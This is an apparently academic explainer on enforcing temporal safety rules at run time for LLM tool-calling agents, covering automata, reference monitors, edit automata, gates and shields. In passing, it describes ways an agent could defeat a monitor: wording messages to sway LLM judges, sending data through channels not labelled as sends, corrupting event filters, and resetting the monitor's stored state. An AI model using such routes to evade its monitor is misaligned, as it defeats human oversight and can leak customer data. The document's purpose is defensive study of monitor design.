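# Enforcing temporal safety rules at run time with learned monitors

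## Temporal safety rules and the kinds of monitor that enforce them

A temporal safety rule restricts the order in which a system may do things, or how often it may do them. A typical rule is "No one reads a customer record before logging in." A request to read a record breaks this rule only if no login came before it, so judging the request requires knowing the earlier steps. In runtime enforcement, a component called a monitor watches the system while it runs and intervenes before the system breaks a rule.

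Computer scientists developed the idea of a safety property in the 1970s and 1980s for proofs about concurrent programs, and security engineers later based monitors on it. Much of the current interest in such monitors comes from language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) decides which tools to call. Those tools then change databases, send mail or move money. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how people specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in these agents. They judged runtime monitoring the most mature enforcement strategy, but found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences of steps.

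Most older monitors apply an explicit rule. A reference monitor checks every relevant event against such a rule and allows or refuses it. A shield is an enforcer computed from a temporal specification by solving a game, and it must give an acceptable output at every step. A learned monitor takes its state, verdict or event labels from a model fitted to data. Whether it can replace an explicit monitor depends on exactly what that monitor is required to do.

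### Traces, bad prefixes and safety

An event is one step of the watched system that the monitor can observe, such as a call to the tool that reads a record. A trace is the sequence of events in one run, for example "login, read, logout". A prefix, or history, is the part of a trace from its start up to some point, so "login, read" is a prefix of that trace.

Designers have some choice in what counts as an event, and that choice matters for any rule that counts steps. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) give each agent action one position in the trace and record the tool's reply as part of the call, so the reply never adds a position. In the rule language of *MENTOR* (2026), a system for shielding agents that call tools, an event keeps its place in the sequence even if no part of the rule mentions it. Dropping such events before checking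 a rule about "the next two events" can change the result.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definition of safety, treating a property as a set of executions. A property P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has some finite beginning σᵢ (its first i states) such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β. Informally, something bad has happened at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can undo it. Such a beginning is called a bad prefix, a term that *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) traces to Kupferman and Vardi. Under the rule about logging in, a trace that opens with a read is already a bad prefix, and it still violates the rule if a login follows one step later.

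A liveness property, by contrast, requires that something good eventually happens, and every finite history can be extended to a run that satisfies it. An example is "every customer request eventually gets a reply". A reply can still come after any delay, so no event ever completes a violation, and a monitor has no violating event to refuse. Adding a deadline, as in "a reply within ten events", makes this a safety property, because ten events without a reply form a bad prefix. Many everyday requirements mix the two kinds, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, if the requirement is "the customer eventually logs in, and no read happens before that", a monitor can enforce the second part by refusing early reads, but it cannot make the customer log in.

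In the framework of Xiao and colleagues, a rule stays "active" while the session is running and a request still awaits its required response. If the session closes without that response, it counts as a failure. An auditor can report the failure afterwards, but refusing any single event would not have prevented it.

### Reporting a violation and preventing one

Monitoring in the narrow sense means only reporting on an execution. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a monitor that reads the execution step by step and outputs "true", "false" or a question mark for "not yet decided". Under the login requirement, the output stays at the question mark until a bad prefix appears and then changes permanently to "false", but by then someone has already read the record.

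A monitor enforces a temporal safety rule by intervening so that the events that take effect never form a bad prefix. For example, it refuses an unauthorised read, whereas a monitor that only notifies an auditor afterwards is reporting the violation. Enforcement therefore requires access to each event before it takes effect. Tool-calling agents provide this access because the software around the model has to pass on each call. Before a tool runs, Agent-C, the system that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, appends the proposed call to the trace so far and checks whether the longer trace would still comply.

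An enforcing monitor is sound if no bad prefix ever takes effect under it, and transparent if it never alters a run that obeys the rule. For the login requirement, a monitor that refuses every read is sound but not transparent, while one that allows every read is transparent but not sound. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, described this trade-off without using these terms. He noted that a mechanism for a stricter policy also enforces the looser one but may bar runs that the looser one permits. In the extreme case, the stricter policy permits no runs at all. A miss is an event that violates the rule but that the monitor allows, and even one makes the monitor unsound. A false block is an event that complies with the rule but that the monitor refuses, and even one means the monitor is not transparent.

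### An assistant and five rules

Suppose a company runs an assistant that works on customer records. The monitor sees seven kinds of event: login, logout, read (of a record), send (of a message to someone outside), revoke (the customer withdraws permission to send), transfer (of money) and toggle (of a switch on the archive that holds the records). Exactly one event happens at each step. We will consider five example rules, each as if it were the only one in force.

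| Rule | What it requires | A bad prefix | What the monitor must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login rule | No read unless a login has occurred since the last logout | login, logout, read | Whether the session is open |
| Revocation rule | No send after a revoke | revoke, login, send | Whether a revoke has ever occurred |
| Transfer rule | At most three transfers ever | transfer, four times | The number of transfers so far, from 0 to 3 |
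| Toggle rule | One toggle event both locks and unlocks the archive, which starts unlocked; no read while it is locked | toggle, read | Whether the number of toggles so far is even or odd |
| Cooling-off rule | No send within the two events after a read | read, login, send | Which of the last two events were reads |

Rules like these already appear in the literature. The login rule closely resembles one that Kamath and colleagues took from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, where the agent must confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. The revocation rule has the same form as Schneider's example, which bans a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Xiao and colleagues handle limits like the transfer rule with a counter that the monitor keeps for the whole session.

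Every rule in the table requires the monitor to store very little, but the rules differ in how far back the decisive event can be. Under the cooling-off rule, nothing older than two events matters. Under the revocation rule, a revoke from ten thousand events ago still determines the verdict. Under the toggle rule, every toggle matters equally, and if the monitor miscounts one, every later verdict on a read is wrong until another miscount cancels the first.

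### The login rule in past-time temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a notation for statements about sequences of events. It extends "and", "or" and "not" with a few operators that refer to other positions in the sequence. Its past-time operators refer only to earlier positions, which suits a monitor because it has access only to events that have already happened.

Two past-time operators are enough here. "Once p" holds at a position if p held there or at any earlier position. "p since q", written p S q, holds at position k if q held at some position j no later than k, and p has held at every position after j up to and including k. *Reelay* (2026), which describes a monitoring tool, defines both operators this way. "Once q" is the special case of "since" in which p is always true.

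With G for "at every position", ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the login rule becomes

G ( read → ( ¬logout S login ) )

This formula means that every read must come after a login, with no logout in between. The weaker formula G ( read → once login ) would wrongly permit the sequence login, logout, read, because a login did occur earlier. The only past-time operator the revocation rule needs is "once": G ( send → ¬once revoke ).

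Definitions of "since" differ on whether the present event counts. Bollig uses a strict version, in which the login must come strictly before the present position and the present event does not count. If each step carries a single event, the strict version and the one in *Reelay* give the same verdict on every read. They differ when one tool call both logs the customer in and fetches the record. *Reelay* accepts that call as the first step of a session and the strict version rejects it, so whoever writes the rule has to know which version the tool implements.

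To check the formula a monitor need not search the whole history again at every step. Havelund and Rosu (2002), in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, used the fact that past-time operators can be computed by looking one step back. Write bₙ for the truth of "¬logout S login" after event n, with b₀ false. Then

bₙ = loginₙ or ( not logoutₙ and bₙ₋₁ )

The monitor stores one bit and updates it using the bit's old value and each new event. Their method turns any past-time formula into such a program, which stores at most one bit per temporal operator, so its memory does not grow with the trace. They also give a shorthand for the pattern and illustrate it with a web server that has rebooted and has not gone down since. Replacing the reboot with a login and the failure with a logout gives the login rule's condition.

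We can build an automaton from the same bit. An automaton here has a finite set of states, a starting state, a table that maps each state and event to the next state, and an output for each state. The automaton for the login rule has three states.

| State | login | logout | read | any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed (start) | open | closed | violation | closed |
| open | open | closed | open | open |
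| violation | violation | violation | violation | violation |

No event leads out of the "violation" state, because no later event can repair a bad prefix. An enforcing monitor keeps the system out of this state by looking up each proposed event in the table. If the event would lead to "violation", the monitor refuses it and leaves the state unchanged. Here is a run of eight proposed events.

| Step | Proposed event | State before | Decision | State after |
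|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | login | closed | allow | open |
| 2 | read | open | allow | open |
| 3 | transfer | open | allow | open |
| 4 | logout | open | allow | closed |
| 5 | send | closed | allow | closed |
| 6 | read | closed | refuse | closed |
| 7 | login | closed | allow | open |
| 8 | read | open | allow | open |

The formula with "once" would have allowed the read at step 6. A monitor that only reports would enter "violation" at that step and stay there whatever the assistant did later, whereas the enforcing monitor refuses one call and lets the rest of the run proceed. The same eight events comply with the other four rules. They satisfy the cooling-off rule because the send at step 5 comes three events after the read at step 2.

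State tracking means updating the state after each event, as in the table. An automaton does this exactly, however long the run lasts. Automata can also express some rules that linear temporal logic cannot. Two states and a violation state are enough for the toggle rule, but no formula of linear temporal logic over these events can distinguish an even number of toggles from an odd number.

### Where learning can enter

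A model can replace the table by reading the history and giving the verdict itself. The model may be a recurrent network, a neural network that reads one event at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers, which it updates at each event. It may instead be a transformer, the design behind current language models, which computes its output from all the events in its input at once and weights each by its learned relevance to the others. A transformer's context window is the maximum length of its input, and an event that has dropped out of the window can affect the verdict only through a summary. Either kind of model has to track the state itself from its view, which is whatever it still has of the history when it gives the verdict, whether a window, a summary or an internal state.

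DynaGuard, a language model that checks an agent's output against user-written policies, is a working example. Kamath and colleagues describe a τ-bench case in which a simulated customer asks to return a camera and supplies an order number. With DynaGuard in place, the agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without first confirming the customer's identity. DynaGuard failed to enforce a temporal rule of the simplest kind, but this is a single case, chosen by researchers who were presenting a rival system.

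Another approach keeps the automaton and uses a model only to supply its input. The table above assumes that someone has already decided which steps are logins. Fixed tests can often do this easily. Xiao and colleagues test the tool's name, arguments and results, with no model in the checking loop. Even structured calls need some care, though. In Kamath and colleagues' specification for order lookups, an earlier identity check counts only if it did not return an error and the customer it found owns the order. When a tool returns free prose, or the customer revokes permission in the middle of a chatty message, a fixed test may not be able to identify the event. Event labelling turns such text into the propositions that a rule mentions. *MENTOR* extracts labels from free-text tool outcomes. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, TemporalGuard maps the messages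 of a conversation to propositions and checks past-time formulas over the result.

The argument for having a language model label each message and an automaton track the history is that labelling one message is a smaller task than judging a whole history. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) reports that language models were very effective at labelling individual propositions, and examines their limitations in evaluating temporal patterns in a separate experiment. But a labelling error can still make the monitor fail. If the model labels "we could not verify you" as a login, the automaton correctly follows its transition table, moves to "open" and allows every read until the next logout.

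A learning algorithm can also produce the automaton itself. Given recorded traces that someone has marked as compliant or not, it looks for a small table of states and moves that agrees with the marks. At run time such a monitor is as exact and as quick as a handwritten one, and an engineer can inspect its table. But if no recorded run contained a read after a logout, the table can agree with every mark without treating "open" and "closed" differently after a logout. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a related idea. As Ferrando (2025) describes it in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, the method abstracts an agent's behaviour into a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them, and computes from it how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state. The chain models the agent, so "unsafe" still has to be defined separately, whereas an automaton learned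 from marked traces has to represent the rule itself correctly.

Ferrando argues that monitor construction and enforcement must remain formal, with no learned component deciding the verdict. In his proposal, language models may translate requirements into candidate rules, fill gaps in observations and predict what comes next, and the monitor falls back on its ordinary logic when a prediction proves unreliable. His paper sets out a vision and reports no experiments to test it. The translation happens before the run starts, as part of writing the rule. If the model mistranslates a requirement, the automaton will enforce the wrong rule.

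## How a reference monitor enforces a rule, and which rules it can enforce

The idea of a reference monitor comes from work on shared computers for the US Air Force in the early 1970s. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one machine at the same time, so the machine had to withstand a hostile user who could write and run programs on it. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) argued that designers had to build in protection against such a user from the start, because patching an existing system would not provide it.

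Three requirements for a reference monitor have since become standard. The system must invoke it for every relevant event, unauthorized people must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works correctly.

Using a large learned model makes little difference to whether the monitor is always invoked. That depends on the software that passes on each tool call, which can consult either a neural network or a table, although a slow or expensive model gives engineers a reason to skip some calls. A learned monitor is harder to make tamper-proof. Engineers can deny the assistant access to the model's weights, the numbers set by training, but if the model reads messages, the assistant or an outsider can word them to change its verdict. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) found this with several language-model judges.

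The demand that people can verify the monitor is the hardest for a learned monitor to meet. The login rule's transition table has twelve entries, and a reader can check each one against the rule. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can read the rule off them, so engineers mostly have to rely on testing. Anderson considered testing weak evidence of security. Every known attempt by "tiger teams" of experts to break into existing systems had succeeded, but he argued that even a failed attempt would not have shown that a system was secure, because other flaws could remain. Likewise, a learned monitor that judges ten thousand test traces correctly may still misjudge the next one.

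### A security automaton for the revocation rule

Schneider described monitors using what he called security automata. These work like the login rule's automaton but need no "violation" state, because they reject any event for which the current state has no transition. Two states are enough for the revocation rule, which forbids any send after a revoke.

| State | revoke | send | any other event |
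|---|---|---|---|
| permitted (start) | revoked | permitted | permitted |
| revoked | revoked | no transition | revoked |

As with the login rule, the monitor looks up each step before the assistant takes it. But if the automaton has no transition for the step, Schneider's monitor terminates the assistant.

Suppose the assistant proposes send, read, revoke, login, send. The first send and the read leave the automaton in "permitted". The revoke moves it to "revoked", and the login leaves it there. The automaton has no transition from that state for the last send, so the monitor halts the assistant before the message goes out.

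Halting the target (the system under watch) is harsher than refusing a single call. We treated the login rule as refusing a call. Schneider considered a monitor that may notify the target instead of halting it, so that the target can try another step. He concluded that this option would not change which policies a monitor can enforce.

Monitors of this kind can also be combined. Running one monitor for the login rule and another for the cooling-off rule enforces both, and Schneider recommended splitting complicated policies this way. But if the monitors refuse single events instead of halting the target, each must signal its refusals to the others. Otherwise, the cooling-off monitor would still count a read that the login monitor had refused, and might block an acceptable send.

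### Why watching and halting enforces only safety properties

A monitor that only watches and halts has access to just one run, not the others the system might have produced. It can therefore enforce a policy only if each run can be judged on its own. Schneider gives information flow as an example of a policy that doesn't meet this condition, because whether the value of a variable x leaks into a variable y depends partly on the values y takes in other possible runs.

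The monitor also has no access to the future. Write ok(σ) for "run σ complies with the policy", and suppose that a finite history τ would not comply if the system stopped there. The system may indeed stop there, so the monitor has to prevent τ, even if some continuation would have put things right. For an enforceable policy, then,

if not ok(τ), then not ok(τσ) for every continuation σ.

Finally, a monitor can halt a run only after finitely many steps. Every run that it rejects must therefore have a finite beginning σᵢ that it rejects:

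if not ok(σ), then not ok(σᵢ) for some i.

If a run violates such a policy, some finite prefix σᵢ of the run also violates it, and so does every continuation of σᵢ. This makes the policy a safety property, with σᵢ as the bad prefix.

Schneider illustrated the limit with an automaton that bars a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except providing the service. The seller can still satisfy this automaton by doing nothing. The stronger rule that every paying customer gets the service is not a safety property, and halting the seller would prevent the service from ever being provided.

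The argument shows that every policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but there are safety properties it cannot enforce. Schneider gave the example of a rule that no user may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A wait that exceeds the limit is a bad prefix, but the monitor cannot prevent it because it cannot stop time from passing. He also assumed that the automaton's state fits in finite memory, but a rule about a variable's running total can need an ever-growing amount of memory. The section on partial histories covers how tighter memory limits affect a monitor.

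### Monitors that hold events back

The restriction to safety properties depends on what a monitor can do to an event. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress events and insert their own. It models them as edit automata. At each step, an edit automaton's action depends on its current state and the next event the target attempts. It either outputs an event and leaves the target's event pending, or removes the target's event without outputting anything. To let an event through, it outputs a copy and then removes the original.

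An edit automaton can hold events back until they form part of a compliant run. One of the paper's examples is the rule that every non-empty run must eventually include an audit. This is not a safety property, because an audit could still follow any finite sequence of events. Suppose the target proposes read, transfer, audit. The automaton suppresses the read and the transfer but lets the target continue as if both had happened. When the audit arrives, the automaton outputs read, transfer and audit in that order, and from then on it lets everything through. If no audit ever arrives, it outputs nothing, and the empty run complies with the rule.

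Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for every "infinite renewal property", provided that the empty run complies and a program can check whether a given finite run complies. Under such a property, an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes comply. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties. Edit automata that must reproduce compliant runs exactly can enforce no other properties, except in one corner case where only a single compliant continuation remains and the monitor can compute it.

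The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is outside the class. A program could always open the next file before it closes the previous one. It closes every file eventually, so the run complies, but after the first event at least one file is always open. A monitor that waited until all files were closed would hold back the whole run forever.

The method also assumes that nothing outside the monitor's control needs the event in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the target to receive the reply, and then decide not to send the email after all. Even a read can cause this problem, because our assistant may need the record's contents to choose its next step, and a suppressed read returns no contents.

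### Rules that no program can check

A monitor must finish its check before it can act. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues credit both Viswanathan and the team of Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider with observing that a monitor can enforce a property only if a program can decide whether it holds.

A safety property can fail this test. Suppose the assistant could also submit programs for execution, and a rule forbade submitting any program that would run forever. A violation is complete as soon as the program is submitted, so the rule is a safety property. But Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. A monitor that refused every program it could not prove would stop would be sound, but it would also refuse some harmless programs, so it would not be transparent.

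Hamlen and his co-authors also compared monitoring with analysing a program before it runs. Ligatti and colleagues summarise the result as showing that monitors with access to the program's text can enforce strictly more properties than such analysis can. None of these results limits enforcement of our five example rules, because a small finite automaton can check each of them.

### Events that a monitor can see but not prevent

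Schneider's clock example shows that some events are beyond a monitor's control. Basin and colleagues built this into the theory by distinguishing controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, from events it can only observe.

Suppose time advances in ticks that nobody can stop. A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids any login for three ticks after a failure. It cannot prevent failures or ticks, but only a login can complete a violation, and the monitor can block logins. It cannot enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three ticks of each request. If three ticks pass after a request without a delivery, the run still complies, but another tick may come next and violate the rule before the monitor can act. Halting the system earlier would not help, because time continues after a halt.

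The general result replaces safety with a stricter condition, which requires every violating run to have a bad prefix whose last event the monitor can control. A monitor can enforce a rule if and only if the rule meets this condition, the empty run complies, and a program can decide which finite histories are still acceptable. Schneider's argument gave only a necessary condition.

All five of our example rules satisfy the stricter condition because their violations always end with a read, a send or a transfer, which the software around the assistant can refuse. The monitor has to observe logout, revoke and toggle events but doesn't have to block them. Blocking a revoke would make no sense, because it would stop customers from withdrawing their permission. A monitor might fail to enforce a rule that requires a reply within ten events. It could reserve the tenth event for the reply by refusing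 everything else, but a customer's revoke might come tenth instead.

Designers can check for such problems before they deploy a rule. Basin and colleagues showed that an algorithm can decide whether a monitor can enforce a rule written as a finite automaton or a formula of linear temporal logic. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the automaton or formula, though the running time may grow exponentially. No algorithm can decide the question for every rule written as a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with an unbounded stack.

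*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) puts the earlier models into one scheme by treating a monitor's ability to suppress an event separately from its ability to insert one.

| Kind of event | Can the monitor suppress it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example from Khoury and Hallé |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email |
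| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before a request |
| Observable | no | no | none given |

In this scheme, Schneider treats every event as suppressible, and Ligatti and colleagues treat every event as controllable. The events that Basin and colleagues call controllable are only suppressible here, since their monitors never insert anything. Khoury and Hallé restate the condition for holding events back. A monitor may wait for a run to become compliant only if it can suppress every event that occurs during the wait and insert it later, so a single email during that time rules the method out.

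### The gate before an irreversible action

Sends and transfers are hard or impossible to undo, so a monitor for our assistant has to evaluate them before they happen. Ray's July 2026 preprint, mentioned above, analyses a monitor of this kind, which Ray calls a gate. The gate checks each proposed action against the history of actions that have already taken effect, then allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. A blocked action does not enter the history.

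The gate may also consult a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether an email contains personal data. Ray's first theorem assumes that these answers are always correct. It also assumes that the gate is a deterministic automaton with some extra storage, namely registers for data such as a customer's name, and counters. By Theorem 1, such a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if

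- the policy is a safety property, and
- an automaton of the same type, using the same facts, recognises exactly the finite histories that contain no bad prefix.

The theorem leaves out the policy that permits no runs at all.

One half of the proof constructs the gate from the automaton that recognises the good histories. The gate simulates this automaton and blocks every action that would lead to a bad state, so no bad prefix can take effect, and it never blocks an action in a compliant run.

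For the other half, suppose that a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some infinite run x violates the policy, although every finite beginning of x is also the beginning of some compliant run. Suppose that a system proposes the events of x one after another. At each step, the history followed by the proposed event is the beginning of some compliant run, and transparency requires the gate to allow the event in that run. The gate has the same information in x, so it allows the event there too. It therefore allows all of x, which contradicts soundness. The required automaton runs the gate on a finite history and rejects the history at the first event that the gate does not allow.

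Ray makes a slip in defining a sound gate as one that never lets a bad prefix take effect. The run x has no bad prefix, so letting it through would not count as unsound. The proof works if soundness requires the whole run that takes effect to comply, which is how Ligatti and colleagues define it. With that change, the theorem naturally extends Schneider's result to monitors that refuse single actions. Ray does not claim the classical part as new.

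Ray adds that the same limit applies to any gate a computer can run. Such a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and a program with access to the same facts can decide whether a history is still good. A neural network that reads the history and returns a verdict is a gate in this sense, so replacing an automaton with one does not make any more rules enforceable. Randomising the decisions does not help either, if the gate must be sound and transparent with probability one.

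ProbGuard predicts the agent's behaviour, but prediction does not enlarge the class of enforceable rules either. If a gate blocks payments that the customer will probably not confirm, it will sometimes block one that the customer would have confirmed. A learned model can still supply the facts that the gate consults, but it will sometimes get them wrong. The section on monitors that err covers Ray's separate statistical theorems about these errors.

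### Pay, then confirm

Ray's Proposition 1 compares the gate with an edit automaton on the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". A run that consists of pay and then confirm satisfies the rule, so a transparent gate has to allow the pay. In a run where no confirm ever follows, the gate has the same information when it decides on the pay, so it allows it again. The gate cannot reverse the payment, so it is unsound. Replacing the pay with a different action does not solve the problem, because the gate would then also alter the compliant run.

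An edit automaton can enforce this rule. It suppresses each pay until a confirm arrives, then releases the payments followed by the confirm. One confirm settles all the payments before it, so a compliant run, unlike that of the program with overlapping files, keeps returning to a point where nothing is outstanding.

The comparison shows that the gate enforces a strictly smaller class of policies than the edit automaton, but it does not mean that a designer could replace the gate with an edit automaton. Ray judges each kind of monitor under its own model's assumptions, and the edit automaton's model assumes that the monitor can delay a payment. Suppose the customer confirms only after seeing a receipt. If the monitor holds back the payment, the customer gets no receipt and never confirms. A designer might do better to require a confirm before every pay. The gate can enforce this requirement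 because it is a safety property, but it is a different rule and suits only cases in which customers can confirm in advance.

### Rules with counters

A designer may also want to know whether a rule can ever block anything, since a rule with no bad prefix probably contains a mistake. Ray proves that no algorithm can decide this for all rules that use two counters which can go up, go down and be tested for zero, because such counters can simulate any computer program. An algorithm can decide it, with memory that grows only polynomially, when counters never go down and the rule compares them only with fixed numbers. Once a counter has passed the largest number in the rule, its exact value no longer matters, so the analysis needs only finitely many values. Rules of this kind include the revocation rule and caps such as the transfer rule, even with separate caps for any number of recipients.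 The negative result applies only to this advance check, and a gate can still enforce a rule with two unrestricted counters by updating them as events arrive.

### What the automaton's guarantee rests on

These theorems apply to the events that reach the monitor, as the monitor labels them. The automaton for the revocation rule stops all messages after a revoke only if the monitor labels each one as a send. Schneider warned that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that the definition of "send" has to cover them all. Our assistant might be able to put text into a calendar invitation or save a file in a folder that outsiders can open. If the monitor labels either step as something other than a send, the automaton allows it despite being in the correct state, and the customer's data leaves the company.

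Complete mediation, the requirement that the monitor check every relevant event, can fail even when all the labels are right. An engineer might save time by not forwarding events that would leave the automaton's state unchanged. Schneider allowed this optimisation but pointed out that a target could then defeat the monitor by corrupting the filter that selects events. The monitor's stored state needs protection from tampering too. If the assistant can run commands on the machine that holds the "revoked" bit, it may be able to reset the bit and continue sending.

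The specification also has to be right. Schneider suggested deriving consequences from the formal rule, or running it on particular scenarios, and comparing the results with what people had in mind. Security automata make this easier because existing verification tools accept them. For the revocation rule, a useful scenario is a customer who withdraws permission and gives it again a month later. The rule has no event for renewed permission, so the automaton will refuse every later message to anyone outside the company, and only the people who asked for the rule can say whether they wanted that.

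## How a shield is synthesised from a specification

An enforcer can halt a system, refuse an event or hold an event back only if the system can go without an output for a while, and many controllers cannot. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of traffic lights where a farm road crosses a highway. If the controller is about to turn both lights green, the enforcer has to supply a different output in the same step, such as red for both roads, because the lights must show something while cars approach.

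Computer scientists call such a controller a reactive system. It runs without end and responds to each input immediately, so its enforcer needs an acceptable output at every step. For some rules, this requires planning ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge because close to it no output can prevent the fall. A shield keeps the system out of situations where every output would lead to a violation. An algorithm computes the shield before the system runs.

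### From a rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues first translate the temporal formula into an automaton. It resembles the automaton for the login rule, but it reads an input and an output together at each step.

The designer then supplies a second automaton that models the environment by describing how inputs can respond to outputs. The model can be much coarser than reality, but it must permit everything the real environment can do.

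Running the two automata side by side gives a game between the environment and the system. Each state of the game is a pair of states, one from each automaton. In every round, the environment picks an input and then the system picks an output. The system loses if it breaks the rule while the environment has kept to the model. If the environment does something the model excludes, the system wins, because it only has to work in environments that fit the model.

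The next task is to find the winning region, which contains the states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does within the model. Write δ(g, x, y) for the state that follows state g after input x and output y. Let W₀ be the set of all states in which the system has not lost, and compute

Wᵢ₊₁ = { g in Wᵢ : for every input x there is an output y with δ(g, x, y) in Wᵢ }

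Each round removes from the set every state in which some input leaves the system with no output that keeps the game inside the set. The set can only shrink and the game has finitely many states, so eventually a round removes nothing. The set W that remains is the winning region. The search takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the game.

In state g, after input x, the shield permits exactly those outputs y for which δ(g, x, y) is in W.

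For the login rule, the first round removes no states, because the assistant can always do something other than read a record. The winning region therefore contains both "closed" and "open", and the shield makes the same decisions as the transition table. The other four example rules work the same way. Planning ahead matters only when a system can reach a state that complies with the rule but from which it cannot avoid breaking the rule later.

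### A legal move that leads to a violation

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank. The controller opens and closes an inflow valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and none when it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second in either case. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres. To limit wear, the controller must also keep each new valve setting for at least three seconds.

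Suppose the valve has been closed for a long time and the level is 94 litres. Opening the valve now breaks no rule, but the valve must then stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case the level rises by 2 litres each second and reaches 100. The controller could prevent the overflow only by closing the valve early, which would break the rule about wear.

We find this problem by working backwards to compute the winning region. We can measure the level in whole litres and describe a game state by the current level, the valve setting for the coming second, and the number of further seconds the controller must keep that setting.

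- The first round removes all states with the valve open at 98 or 99 litres, because the level can reach 100 within a second.
- The second round removes the states at 96 and 97 litres in which the valve must stay open for at least one further second, because the level can reach 98 or 99 with the valve still open.
- The third round removes the states at 94 and 95 litres in which the valve must stay open for two further seconds.

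The same rounds remove states at the low end, where a closed valve can cost the tank 1 litre per second. The fourth round removes nothing, which leaves this winning region:

| Valve setting for the coming second | Further seconds it must stay | Levels in the winning region (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| open | 2 | 1 to 93 |
| open | 1 | 1 to 95 |
| open | 0 | 1 to 97 |
| closed | 2 | 4 to 99 |
| closed | 1 | 3 to 99 |
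| closed | 0 | 2 to 99 |

The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres and closing it below 4, the same limits Alshiekh and colleagues report. Their game has 602 states, and their program computed a shield for the tank in less than a second.

A learned monitor that replaced the shield would have to learn the winning region as well as the rule. Suppose it were trained on recorded runs, each labelled only by whether it broke a rule. If the inflow is seldom at its maximum while nothing flows out, most runs in which the valve opened at 94 litres would be labelled compliant, and the monitor would be unlikely to learn to block that move.

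By planning ahead, the shield can also enforce the rule that our assistant must reply within ten events, which a customer could otherwise break by revoking at the tenth event. Suppose the model limits customers to two events in a row. The assistant then acts at least once during events eight, nine and ten. If it has not replied in the first seven events, the shield replaces its next action with the reply. Without the limit on customers, the system has no winning strategy.

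### What the guarantee depends on

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always has at least one action to offer and that the system never breaks the rule as long as the environment fits the model. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a violation whatever the system did afterwards.

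Both results depend on the model. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, the shield would still forbid opening the valve at 94 litres, although the tank could not overflow. If the inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still permit opening the valve at 93 litres, and the level could then rise to 102.

A common objection to shields is that they need a model of the environment, and Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach. They argue that a model is unavoidable wherever the safe actions depend on the state of the environment, because nobody can identify those actions without one. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to the rule, though. For example, how much energy the tank's heater uses depends on the level in an unknown way, but the model can omit this. Some rules need no environment model. Bloem and colleagues assume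 that any input can arrive at any time, which works for the traffic lights because red for both roads is always acceptable. Other researchers learn the model from data, which a later section covers.

### Shields before and after a learning agent

Alshiekh and colleagues built their shields for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent has to try actions to learn their effects, so it may break safety rules during training.

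A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at each step. A shield placed after the agent lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. The second arrangement also works for an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When the shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the designer can penalise that action or credit it with the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the trained agent may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions. The shield then carries out the first safe one and chooses an action itself only if none is safe.

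The usual proofs that a learning algorithm converges assume a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. An environment combined with a shield is also a Markov decision process, so the proofs still apply, though the agent must generally be able to observe the shield's state as well as the environment's.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested the method on five tasks.

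| Task | Time to compute the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs | 2 s | Only unshielded agents received negative rewards |
| Robot in a 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | 0.6 s | Only a shielded agent that ranked three actions, without penalties, found the best path |
| Car driving around a block | 2 s | The shielded car never crashed; the unshielded car still crashed at the end of training |
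| Water tank | under 1 s | Agents with and without a shield found an optimal policy, but shielded agents found it sooner |
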